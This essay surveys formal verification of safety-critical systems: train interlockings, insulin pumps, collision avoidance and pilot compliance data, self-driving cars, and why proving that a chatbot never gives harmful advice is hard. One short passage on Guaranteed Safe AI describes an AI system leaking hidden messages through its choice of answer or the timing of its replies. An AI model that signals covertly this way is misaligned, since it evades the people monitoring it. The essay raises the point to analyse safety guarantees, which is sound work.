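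One requirement was that the autopilot "shall be capable of climbing at a defined rate", within the limits of the engines and airspeed. The team first had to decide whether those limits restricted the climb itself or only determined when the autopilot had to manage it. They then had to replace the word "climbing", because the part of the software they were checking contains only sensor readings and commands. They checked that the software commands the aircraft to pitch upwards whenever it is climbing too slowly. They assumed that the aircraft then climbs, which aerospace experts confirmed but nobody proved.

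All but eight of the requirements needed assumptions of this kind. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, because control engineers have their own mathematics for stability. But a manager who reads "verified: the aircraft can climb" in a summary would misunderstand what the team had proved.

### Trains

Railways can go further with proofs about logic, because much of what keeps trains apart is already logic. The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the *B method*. A programmer starts from an abstract description, such as "no two trains occupy the same section", and adds detail in steps until it is precise enough for a computer to translate into a program. Each step produces formulae, and proving them shows that the more detailed description still satisfies the one before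 it.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, reports that line 14 required about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of program text and 27,800 proofs. Software found more than 90% of the proofs automatically, and people needed about seven person-months for the rest, far less manual work than the seL4 kernel required. The developers reported that neither testing nor the first years of service revealed any bugs in the proved software. This is strong evidence for the method, but it comes from one program on one closed line.

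Engineers also use proofs for *interlockings*, the equipment that prevents signallers from putting trains on conflicting paths. For example, if a single track between two stations has a signal at each end, the two signals must never be green together. The program turns a signal green only if the track is empty and the other signal is red. This requirement looks like an obvious inductive invariant, because if the signals are not both green now, the next change cannot make them both green.

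The check fails if the program handles both requests in the same cycle, because each signal's check finds the other signal red and both turn green. A verifier finds this fault immediately, and the engineer can correct it by making the program handle one request at a time.

A real junction may have 45 points, signals and track sections, each in one of two states, which gives 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) combinations. As with the water tank, a solver can look for a single step from a permitted combination to a forbidden one instead of checking every combination in turn. Sometimes the step it finds starts from a combination that could never arise. Engineers then have to prove that this combination can't arise before the main proof can succeed.

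All of this assumes that the interlocking has correct information about where the trains are. Many railways detect a train by the electric current that its wheels carry from one rail to the other. The crushed leaves that lengthen braking distances can also insulate the wheels from the rails, so an occupied section appears empty. A proof about the interlocking's logic doesn't cover this failure, and railways where it is a concern add a second detection method.

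### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes have to take the insulin their bodies no longer make. An *artificial pancreas* partly automates this. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program predicts the level about 30 minutes ahead, and a pump delivers insulin. Too much insulin can lower glucose far enough to kill, while too little leaves it high, which damages the body over time.

Physiologists describe the process with differential equations, much as engineers describe an aircraft, but the numbers that go into the equations are different. In a much simplified example with invented figures, suppose somebody's glucose is 7 millimoles per litre. A meal will raise it by 15, and the pump gives enough insulin to lower it by 15, so it should return to 7. If the person then goes for a run and insulin works 30% better than usual, glucose falls to 2.5, well below the hypoglycaemia threshold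 of 3.9.

Now let a cautious modeller allow the meal to be 20% larger or smaller than the person estimated, and insulin to work up to 30% better or worse. If L is the drop that the dose would normally cause, staying above 3.9 in the worst case requires

7 + 12 − 1.3·L ≥ 3.9, so L can be at most 11.6.

Staying below 10, the usual upper target, requires

7 + 18 − 0.7·L ≤ 10, so L must be at least 21.4.

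No single dose meets both conditions. Measuring glucose and adjusting the dose helps, as feedback does with a chaotic system. But injected insulin acts for hours and the pump cannot remove it, whereas an aircraft responds to its controls within seconds.

In *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) describe the same combination of a meal and exercise as a case that controlled studies may miss. They also report that users of these systems spend a good deal of time with high glucose after meals, despite good results in controlled studies. They propose fitting the equations to each patient and updating them with sensor data. They also propose training a second model to predict when the person tends to exercise, so that engineers could simulate the most likely dangerous sequences first.

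The failed proof requires narrower ranges, and fitting the model to one patient provides them. Searching likely sequences first is a sensible way to test, but it leaves out unlikely ones, which may still occur over the years that people wear these devices.

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed researchers to use a model of this kind, a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua with 300 virtual patients, instead of animal trials before testing a dosing program on people. This saved years of work, and the virtual patients probably resemble human patients better than animals do. But the simulator did not replace clinical trials, and passing its tests does not prove that a dosing program is safe. Even if all 300 virtual patients stay safe, the failure rate among similar patients could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The first version also did not represent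 how a person's response to insulin changes during the day.

Stronger proofs are possible for the insulin pump itself. Engineers can prove that its software never delivers more than a set amount in any hour, because that property concerns the software and motor rather than the patient's body. This cap limits the harm from a software fault, but a dose below it may still be too much for someone who has skipped a meal.

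### What the successful cases share

Four features help to explain why the proofs went further for aircraft and trains than for insulin:

| | ACAS X | Paris line 14 | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Few: heights, speeds, distance, angle | Many, but developers could divide them up | Few that the device measures, many that it does not |
| Laws | Laws of motion | Rules that people wrote | Known in outline, with numbers that vary by person and day |
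| Surroundings | Open sky with other pilots | A closed line without drivers | Meals, exercise and illness |
| Safe state | None, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air | A stationary train | None at once, because the insulin keeps working |

Of the four features, only known laws are fully present in both successful cases. ACAS X has neither controlled surroundings nor a place to stop, but an encounter lasts less than a minute, so the intruder has little time to manoeuvre unexpectedly. Instead of a safe stopping state, the theorem uses a region from which a safe manoeuvre still exists. A device that lacks one of the four features may therefore still suit the method if its designers can shorten the time the guarantee has to cover, or prove that a safe action is always available during that time.

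## Representing the people in the system

The theorem about ACAS X assumes that the pilot starts to follow the advice on time and then keeps following it, which the laws of motion cannot establish. The model still has to contain something in the pilot's place. Modellers usually choose one of these:

| Choice | What the model contains for a pilot told to climb | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
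| Fixed response | The pilot starts within 5 seconds and climbs at the advised rate or faster | Pilots always respond at least this well |
| Probability of error | The pilot ignores the advice one time in ten | The figure is right for this situation |
| Set of allowed behaviours | The pilot does anything the aircraft can do, or anything the rules permit | Nobody goes outside the set |
| Model learned from data | The pilot responds with a probability that depends on the traffic and the advice | Future encounters resemble the recorded ones |
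| Average over many people | Nine pilots in ten respond, and the model does not say which | People do not all make the same mistake together |

### The textbook pilot

Large passenger and cargo aircraft all over the world carry TCAS, the older system that the FAA designed ACAS X to succeed. Like ACAS X, it times its advice for a pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to reach a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot starts from level flight after a delay of d seconds, the height gained t seconds after the advice is about

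25·(t − d) − 39 feet,

where the 39 feet allow for the 3 seconds it takes to reach the full rate. After 25 seconds, the textbook pilot has gained about 460 feet. One who waits 12 seconds has gained about 290 feet, and one who ignores the advice has gained nothing. The 7 extra seconds of delay cost 175 feet, which is more than the 100-foot vertical limit for a near mid-air collision.

A fixed response is a sound choice if every pilot does at least this well, but radar recordings show that pilots often fall short. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. They could assess 1,032 cases in which TCAS's first advice lasted at least 8 seconds. After 8 seconds, pilots were following the advice correctly in 38% of cases.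 The response was too weak in 24% and excessive in 5%, and in 34% the aircraft was moving the opposite way.

That last figure spread quickly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation, states that 34% of responses were manoeuvres in the opposite direction. Most of those responses probably were not opposite manoeuvres. In about nine out of ten of these cases, TCAS had told the pilot to level off, typically while the aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute reacts exactly as TCAS is designed to assume, then eight seconds after the advice the pilot has been slowing the climb for 3 seconds, at 483 feet a minute per second, and the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. A count based only on the direction of travel can record this correct response as the opposite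 of what TCAS advised.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method of counting to a later edition. It compares the aircraft's change in vertical speed with the change a textbook pilot could have achieved in the same time, allowing for some error in the radar data. By this method, pilots were following 55% of the advice after 8 seconds, responding weakly to 31%, not responding to 9% and overdoing 4%. They moved the wrong way in 10 of 1,029 cases, or 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may exaggerate how often pilots move the wrong way, but they want data recorded on board aircraft before deciding which method is better.

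After 8 seconds, pilots were correctly following only 85 of 270 instructions to climb or descend, even on the more generous count. Assuming a longer delay in the model would cover pilots who were simply slow, but many of the others were not. Of 35 pilots who had not responded to advice to climb after 8 seconds, 13 no longer needed to 4 seconds later because the conflict was over. Of the remaining 22, 20 had still not responded and two had started to move the wrong way.

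### Why a survey found only 11%

An earlier survey suggests that pilots comply far more often. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey*, estimates of the share of advice that pilots do not follow had ranged from 1% to 35%, so EUROCONTROL asked pilots directly, and 3,800 volunteers replied. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, put the share at around 11%.

The survey and the radar study measured different things. The survey relied on pilots' memories of the previous five years and their own judgement of whether they had followed the advice. A pilot who climbed at 900 feet a minute and saw the other aircraft pass safely may well remember complying, but the radar study normally required 1,200 feet a minute. If any response in the right direction counts as following the advice, the second radar count shows that only 10% was not followed, close to the survey's 11%. The match is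 partly coincidence, though, because about half of the pilots who admitted not following the advice said they had responded too weakly or too strongly.

The American researchers Londner and Moss (2017) used yet another definition of compliance in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*. They counted pilots as complying with advice to climb or descend if they reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By that standard, pilots complied in 56% of 80,955 encounters. This figure can't be used in a proof that assumes a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, because it includes pilots who climbed at less than a third of that rate.

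Ignoring the advice is often harmless. Pilots in the survey most often said they ignored it because they could see the other aircraft. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories occurred when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet vertically. But pilots sometimes watch the wrong aircraft. In one European case, a pilot did not respond to advice to climb, and the two aircraft passed within 24 feet of each other vertically and less than a nautical mile horizontally.

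Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, so it is useful even though pilots often depart from the expected response. Assuming that response is too optimistic to support a guarantee for every encounter. Engineers can make the assumption more realistic by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which Blajev and Drozdowski identify as the only barrier that limits the consequences when pilots respond incorrectly. A proof then needs evidence about the autopilot, which is easier to get than evidence about pilots, although pilots can still disconnect the autopilot.

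### The Boeing 737 MAX

A fault can also change how people respond to it. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

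The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made, based on FAA guidance, when it assessed this hazard before the aircraft entered service. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that this would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the extra force on the controls, and that they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

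Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. But it produced the nose-down movement directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause it. In the real failures, the same reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in the simulator had to deal with one symptom, while the airline crews had to work out what several had in common. Boeing had evidence about

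P(prompt response | nose-down movement),

but the safety assessment needed

P(prompt response | nose-down movement, stall warning and conflicting instruments).

Three crews encountered the fault and responded differently. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the pilots switched off the electric motor that was moving the nose down, and landed safely. The crew on the accident flight countered MCAS more than 20 times in about 6 minutes but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew appears to have switched off the motor and later switched it back on. The NTSB stressed that its report was about the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

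The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the board recommended better methods of validating assumptions about pilots. It also wanted Boeing to change alerts, procedures or training where necessary to limit the harm when pilots don't respond as assumed. A modeller can apply this advice by rerunning the proof without the expected response. If the aircraft is then unsafe, the response is a safety-critical component and should be tested under the conditions in which it will have to work.

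### Putting a probability on mistakes

Nuclear engineers have long accepted that operators sometimes fail, and they estimate how often. Their methods are known as *human reliability analysis*. One of these, SPAR-H, starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and multiplies it by factors for the circumstances. High stress doubles it, and a highly complex situation multiplies it by 5. A diagnosis that involves both fails with probability

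0.01 · 2 · 5 = 0.1.

Another analyst might consider the stress normal and the situation only moderately complex, which has a factor of 2. The estimate for the same crew and fault would then be 0.02, a fifth as much.

The International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study tested predictions like these against the performance of fourteen crews of licensed operators, who dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden research centre in Norway. Teams using about a dozen methods had predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task and what would make it difficult. In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. Nearly all the crews did this in time when the usual radiation alarms worked. In a harder version, another fault concealed the usual signs, and about half the crews took too long.

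The methods were better at distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones than at estimating the probability of failure. Estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some methods gave failure probabilities that were too low for the tasks crews found hardest. In a later American study, more than one team applied the same method and their answers still varied, so part of the disagreement came from the analysts' judgement.

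Simulator studies can't settle small probabilities, because crews are scarce. Even if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 19%

at 95% confidence. Human reliability analysis is therefore useful for finding the tasks that most need a clearer alarm or more time. If a safety claim depends on an operator failing only once in 10,000 attempts, a reader should ask where that number came from.

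Formal methods can use such probabilities directly. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that finds an injured person during an evacuation. The robot can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional rescuer, who may have more urgent work. A program estimates how likely the survivor is to agree, and a solver then looks for the strategy that uses the fewest resources while meeting a safety requirement with at least a stated probability.

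Suppose, using invented numbers, that help must arrive within 7 minutes. A willing survivor needs 2 minutes and a rescuer needs 6. If the survivor refuses after 2 minutes, the rescuer arrives after 8, which is too late. If the robot asks the survivor, it therefore meets the deadline only if the survivor agrees. If the requirement is a 75% chance of success and the program predicts an 80% chance of agreement, asking satisfies the requirement. But if only 60% of such people agree, the robot succeeds 60% of the time, even if the solver's calculation is correct. Lestingi and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and they have so far tested the approach only in simulation.

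Giving the solver a range instead of a single estimate would be safer. If the evidence supports anything from 60% to 90%, the solver has to plan for 60%, and the robot calls the rescuer. This takes up some of the rescue service's time, but the claim no longer depends on one uncertain number.

### Everything a pedestrian could do

A modeller who distrusts probabilities can use a nondeterministic model, which lists what people may do without saying how likely each action is. For road users, the list is a reachable set, which contains every position on the map they could get to. If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres a second in any direction, then after t seconds they could be anywhere within 3t metres of where they started.

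Suppose a self-driving car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². A simple way to guarantee safety is to require the car to be stationary before the pedestrian could reach its path. If the pedestrian needs T seconds to get there, the car's speed v must satisfy

0.5 + v/8 ≤ T, so v ≤ 8·(T − 0.5).

| Distance from the pedestrian to the car's path | Time to reach it | Highest speed for the car |
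|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.5 s | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 s | 14 km/h |
| 4.5 m | 1.5 s | 29 km/h |
| 6.7 m | 2.2 s | 50 km/h |

People on an ordinary pavement are often within a metre and a half of the traffic, so the car would have to wait until they left. The rule is too strict when the car is far enough away to stop short of the pedestrian, but relaxing it there wouldn't help once the car is about to pass. A speed of 3 metres a second is only a gentle run. A child chasing a ball could be faster, and allowing for that would lower every speed in the table further.

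Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, a name Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause gave it in a 2010 study of robots in crowds. They argued that more accurate predictions of each individual would not solve it, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A model that treats every pedestrian as a separate hazard leaves out this cooperation, so the robot finds no safe path where a person could easily walk through.

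Researchers at the Technical University of Munich shrink the set by assuming that road users obey certain traffic rules. For instance, a pedestrian may walk along the pavement but may not step out in front of a car that has priority, so the car can pass at 50 km/h. If somebody breaks a rule, the researchers drop that assumption for that person, and the set expands again. This works when the violation is visible early, as when a driver approaches a red light much too fast. But a pedestrian who steps off the kerb a metre and a half from the car's path can be in front of it within half a second, and a car doing 50 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop.

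*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, changes the specification as well as the assumptions. Its aim is that a self-driving car should never *cause* an accident, which is weaker than never being in one. On a motorway, the car must keep far enough back to stop in time if the vehicle in front brakes hard. Let both be travelling at v. During its reaction time ρ, the car behind may still be accelerating at a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The gap has to be at least

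v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B).

For v = 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², this comes to 79 metres. The last term is the stopping distance of the vehicle in front. If that vehicle hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the term disappears and the gap would have to be 135 metres. The rules don't require a driver to allow for such an abrupt stop. That is defensible, since few motorways could keep traffic moving with gaps that long, but it leaves some collisions outside the guarantee, and the people in the car may care more about avoiding injury than blame.

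Assuming that people will obey traffic law can leave out real hazards, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a marked crossing. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed.

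The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. With the brakes and reaction time in the example above, it could have stopped in about 34 metres. Uber also relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency, but the operator was looking at her phone. Nobody had verified this car against a formal model, but a model that allowed only lawful pedestrians would have had the same gap.

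As a practical compromise, engineers can prove separately that the car avoids everyone who follows the rules and that it starts to brake within half a second when somebody breaks them. The first proof allows the car to move because it does not have to cover people who break the rules. The second does not guarantee that the car will always stop in time, but it rules out what happened in Tempe, where the car had enough distance to stop and did not.

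### Learning from what people did

Data can show when people are likely to depart from the rules. Londner and Moss found that five features of an encounter were enough to describe how pilots' responses to collision-avoidance advice varied in their recordings. The two most influential were whether the advice reversed the aircraft's climb or descent, and whether the pilot was approaching one of two parallel runways. Pilots followed 56% of the advice overall, 29% when it reversed their climb or descent, and 7% when it did so on a parallel approach. Those pilots could often see the other aircraft and would have had to abandon their landing to follow the advice.

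The model gives compliance probabilities from 4% to almost 100%. The highest is for pilots on a parallel approach who are told to descend when they are already descending at about 500 feet a minute. Since descending at 400 feet a minute counts as compliance, a pilot who continued landing without responding to the instruction would be counted as complying.

The variation matters because pilots may be least likely to respond where a response is most needed. With invented numbers, suppose two kinds of encounter are equally common. In one, pilots follow 90% of the advice, and ignoring it leads to a near collision 1% of the time. In the other, they follow 40%, and ignoring it leads to a near collision 3% of the time. The true risk is

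½ · (0.1 · 1% + 0.6 · 3%) = 0.95%.

An analyst who used the averages, 65% compliance and a 2% danger, would get 0.35 · 2% = 0.7% and underestimate the risk by about a quarter. Londner and Moss found a similar effect when they simulated almost four million dangerous encounters. The estimated risk rose as they replaced average probabilities with ones that fitted the situation.

They had to learn those probabilities mainly from harmless encounters, because dangerous ones are rare. The simulation therefore applies the model outside the conditions it was learned from. Pilots who ignore a distant aircraft may react very differently to a close one, which could make the estimated risk too high or too low.

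Predictions get much harder over longer periods and with more possible influences. In the *Fragile Families Challenge*, which a team led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik reported in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades, material hardship and eviction, for American children and their families when the children were 15. The teams had data on more than 4,000 families, with almost 13,000 variables collected from the child's birth to the age of nine.

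The organisers measured success by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 multiplies the typical error by √(1 − 0.2), or about 0.89, so the best model's typical error was only about 11% smaller than that of guessing the average. Complex machine-learning models did little better than a simple formula with four variables that experts had chosen.

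The challenge is evidence against guarantees that depend on what a particular person's life will look like years later. It provides little evidence about immediate choices, such as whether a driver will brake at the next red light, so it does not show that people are unpredictable in general. Over six years, a parent may lose a job or a landlord may sell the family's house, whereas a pilot who hears an instruction has a few options and less than a minute to choose.

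Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented *Centaur*, a model of shorter decisions, in *Nature* in 2025. They trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made was about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

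That is a real improvement, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single choice. Critics also doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. Other researchers removed the description of a task or replaced it with a misleading instruction, and found that Centaur often still predicted the original choices well. A person would have chosen differently, which suggests that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the answers.

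These criticisms would matter little if operators used Centaur only on experiments like those in its training data, because a model can predict well without working as a mind does. They matter a great deal for a safety proof, which has to hold in situations that nobody has recorded, such as a cockpit with a combination of alarms that no crew has met before. A learned model is therefore better suited to finding dangerous situations to test than to ruling them out. Engineers can change advice that the model predicts pilots will ignore, but they still have to consider what happens if pilots ignore advice that it predicts they will follow.

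### Averaging over a million households

Ammann made an exception for large groups, whose members' actions may average out. Electricity use is a good test of this. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt because people cook, wash and go out at different times. Together they use about 1,000 megawatts. If N households each vary by σ and every pair has correlation r, the standard deviation of the total is

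σ·√(N·(1 + (N − 1)·r)).

If the households are independent, r is 0 and the total varies by 1 kW · √1,000,000, which is 1 megawatt, or 0.1% of the demand. An engineer can therefore predict the total very accurately, even though nobody can predict when a particular family will boil a kettle.

With a correlation of only 0.01 between households, the total varies by about 100 megawatts, or 10% of the demand. Adding more households no longer helps much, because the variation per household can't fall below σ·√r, or 0.1 kilowatts. By the law of large numbers, independent variations in demand average out, but variations with a shared cause, such as cold weather, do not.

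A correlation this small is hard to detect by comparing two households. Distinguishing 0.01 from zero would take about 40,000 independent pairs of readings, which is more than two years of half-hourly data, and real readings are not independent. The correlation is much easier to detect in the total, where it raises the standard deviation from 1 megawatt to 100. Anyone who claims that individual behaviour averages out should therefore be able to show records of the whole group.

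Engineers can also include in the model the shared reason that many people act at once. When the penalty shoot-out between England and West Germany ended on 4 July 1990, British electricity demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers switched on their kettles. Grid operators prepare for such surges by reading the television schedules. Once a model includes when a programme ends, much of the remaining variation in people's behaviour is independent from one person to the next.

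The exception for large groups therefore holds only while people act independently or for reasons the model includes. A new shared reason can appear at any time. If an electricity company introduces a cheap night rate and 5% of the million households set a 7-kilowatt car charger to start at midnight, demand rises by 350 megawatts almost at once. Records from before the new rate show no such jump, even if they cover every household for ten years.

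## Handling open-ended language

Each chatbot answer goes to one person, who may act on it alone, so averaging over a million households does not help verify a chatbot. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* excludes chatbots, giving only the brief reason that language is too open. The details matter to a buyer because some narrower claims about language avoid this problem.

### Why "never gives harmful advice" resists proof

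A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice has to cover every message a user might type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens. The tank proof covers infinitely many water levels because one equation describes them all, but nobody has such an equation for messages. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a message's meaning, and two requests for the same thing may share no words.

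The meaning of an answer also depends on what came before it. "Yes, you can take both" is good advice about some pairs of medicines but could kill someone who asked about a different pair. The specification therefore has to refer to the whole conversation, and often to facts the user never mentioned, such as kidney disease.

Even a complete transcript doesn't settle whether the advice did harm. A list of household chemicals that nobody should mix protects most readers and helps the few who want to make a poisonous gas. If a stands for something the reader might do next, the chance of harm is

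P(harm | text) = Σ P(reader does a | text) · P(harm | a),

summed over every possible a. Chemistry and medicine can often supply the last factor. The other one is a model of a stranger's mind, and a proof would need a bound on it that holds for every reader.

The company could instead choose a requirement that is easier to measure and doesn't depend on the reader. For example, it might require every answer about medicines to tell the user to consult a doctor. A program can check that, but an answer recommending a lethal dose would pass if it included this advice. If the company uses a second AI model to score the answers, the most it can prove is that the second model will give them high scores.

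### Putting a bound on what words do to people

A commenter asked Ammann how to over-approximate human psychology. Assuming that a reader may do anything would be sound, but every text would then count as dangerous. The chatbot could not output anything, just as a robot in a crowd stops moving when its model counts every path as unsafe.

Another commenter tried to do better by assuming that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits. This builds on Ammann's defence against hidden messages. If a task has been proved to have only one correct solution, an AI system can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. The commenter warned that the system might leak more through the timing of its answers, that 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year, and that nobody knows a safe value for N.

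I doubt that any value would work for conversation.

Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word answer carries about 1,000 bits. Even a short message can do great damage, because the question supplies most of the content. For example, a one-bit answer of "yes" can kill someone who asks whether to swallow a whole packet of pills. Ammann's version avoids this problem by requiring the answer to be provably correct, but that works only for tasks that people can specify formally.

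A modeller also can't safely take skilled human persuaders as the upper limit, because an AI system might be more persuasive than any of them. The model's range of possible effects on readers would then be too narrow. Knowing the average effect wouldn't be enough either, because a guarantee has to cover the most easily persuaded reader.

### Choosing a definition of harm

Even with a perfect model of the reader, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a starting point in an appendix. They take a *causal model*, which represents what affects what, then assign each outcome a utility (a number for how good it is) and set a default utility for comparison. An event does harm if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

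Whether a chatbot's advice did harm depends heavily on the default, meaning the outcome used for comparison. Suppose someone with chest pain follows a chatbot's advice to rest, and the outcome scores 5 out of 10. It would have scored 3 with no advice and 9 with a doctor's advice. The chatbot did harm if the default is the doctor's advice, but not if the default is no advice. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives an example in which any tip of $20 or more does zero harm, so someone who only wants to minimise harm has no reason to tip more than $20.

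Philosophers have long argued about how to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) develops a causal definition and quotes a philosopher who calls the everyday notion a "Frankensteinian jumble". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) rejects that definition as intractable to calculate and wrong about who harmed whom in complex cases. Its own definition compares what happened to each person with what would have happened to that person under a default action.

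Suppose 50 of 100 patients would recover without treatment and 80 would recover with a drug, but the drug kills 5 who would have recovered without it. On the counterfactual definition, the drug harms those 5 patients, even though 30 more recover. A specification that forbids all harm would rule out the drug, while one that requires better average results would allow it. Doctors running a trial can choose and write down a default, such as the standard treatment, but a general chatbot would need a different default for almost every conversation.

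### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

Robin Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that nobody can completely specify harm for any system if what counts as harm lies outside the specification. Young expresses this claim as an inequality in a shorter 2025 paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*.

Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and S the specification's verdict. The *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone sees the verdict. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much the verdict reveals about it. The theorem states that whenever H(O) is above zero,

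I(O; S) < H(O).

By definition, I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once the verdict is known. The theorem therefore claims that some uncertainty always remains. Young derives it from the assumption that harm is *external* and from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The inequality shows only that I(O; S) is at most H(O), so Young relies entirely on the assumption that harm is external to conclude that I(O; S) is less than H(O).

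The theorem assumes its own conclusion if "external" means that no specification can fully determine the truth, and it is false if "external" means only that the truth originates outside the system. For example, if somebody tosses a fair coin in another room and reports the result accurately, the report conveys the toss's full one bit of entropy, even though the toss happened outside the report. The proof sketch in *What is Harm?* also relies on harm being external.

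The remaining argument, that no finite set of rules captures a concept like harm, is philosophical. Young cites Putnam, Kripke and Quine, and points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia. This is a reasonable case for pessimism about chatbots, but not a proof.

An incomplete specification can also be a safe one. Suppose one in ten draft answers is harmful, so H(O) is about 0.47 bits, and compare two specifications:

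| Specification | Harmful answers it lets through | Harmless answers it blocks | I(O; S)/H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 20% | 0.44 |
| Lenient | 10% | None | 0.83 |

Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of alignment quality. It ranks the lenient specification far above the cautious one, although only the cautious one stops every harmful answer. The cautious specification is a sound over-approximation, which works by losing information, so Young's inequality would not rule out a safety guarantee even if it were true. The practical problem with chatbots is that nobody knows how to describe a set of texts that certainly contains all the harmful ones and still leaves the chatbot much to talk about.

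*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a stated objective must carry about the true one for an agent to reach a given level of performance. One condition is that the true values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Independence is unrealistic for advice, since two nearly identical answers usually do nearly the same amount of harm.

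### What a certificate for text covers

Researchers can prove the narrower claim that certain changes to a text will not change how a program classifies it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) specifies that a text classifier must give the same answer no matter which listed characters or synonyms someone substitutes.

A 20-word film review with 5 options for each word has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible versions. A simple classifier might give each word a score and classify the review as positive if the total is above zero. A verifier can then find the worst case by adding up the lowest of the 5 scores in each position, which takes only 100 look-ups. If that total is still above zero, every version will be classified as positive.

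*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) extends this to neural networks. Its method bounds each layer's outputs in turn, much as verifiers do for collision-avoidance networks, and trains the network to keep the bounds tight.

The guarantee covers only the substitutions on the list. "I'd happily watch it again" may mean the same as the original review, but the proof doesn't cover it because it has a different length and different words. The proof also doesn't show that the listed options are synonyms.

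Large language models are too big for this approach to be practical, so researchers mostly use *randomised smoothing*. A program repeatedly hides random parts of the text, classifies what is left, and takes the most common result. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, the program keeps 5 at random each time, and the classifier labels 90% of the samples harmful. If an attacker replaces one word, the new word appears in 25% of the samples. Even if the label changes on all of those, 65% are still labelled harmful. If the attacker replaces two words, about 45% of the samples contain at least one of them, and the share labelled harmful could fall to about 45%, so the certificate covers only one changed word.

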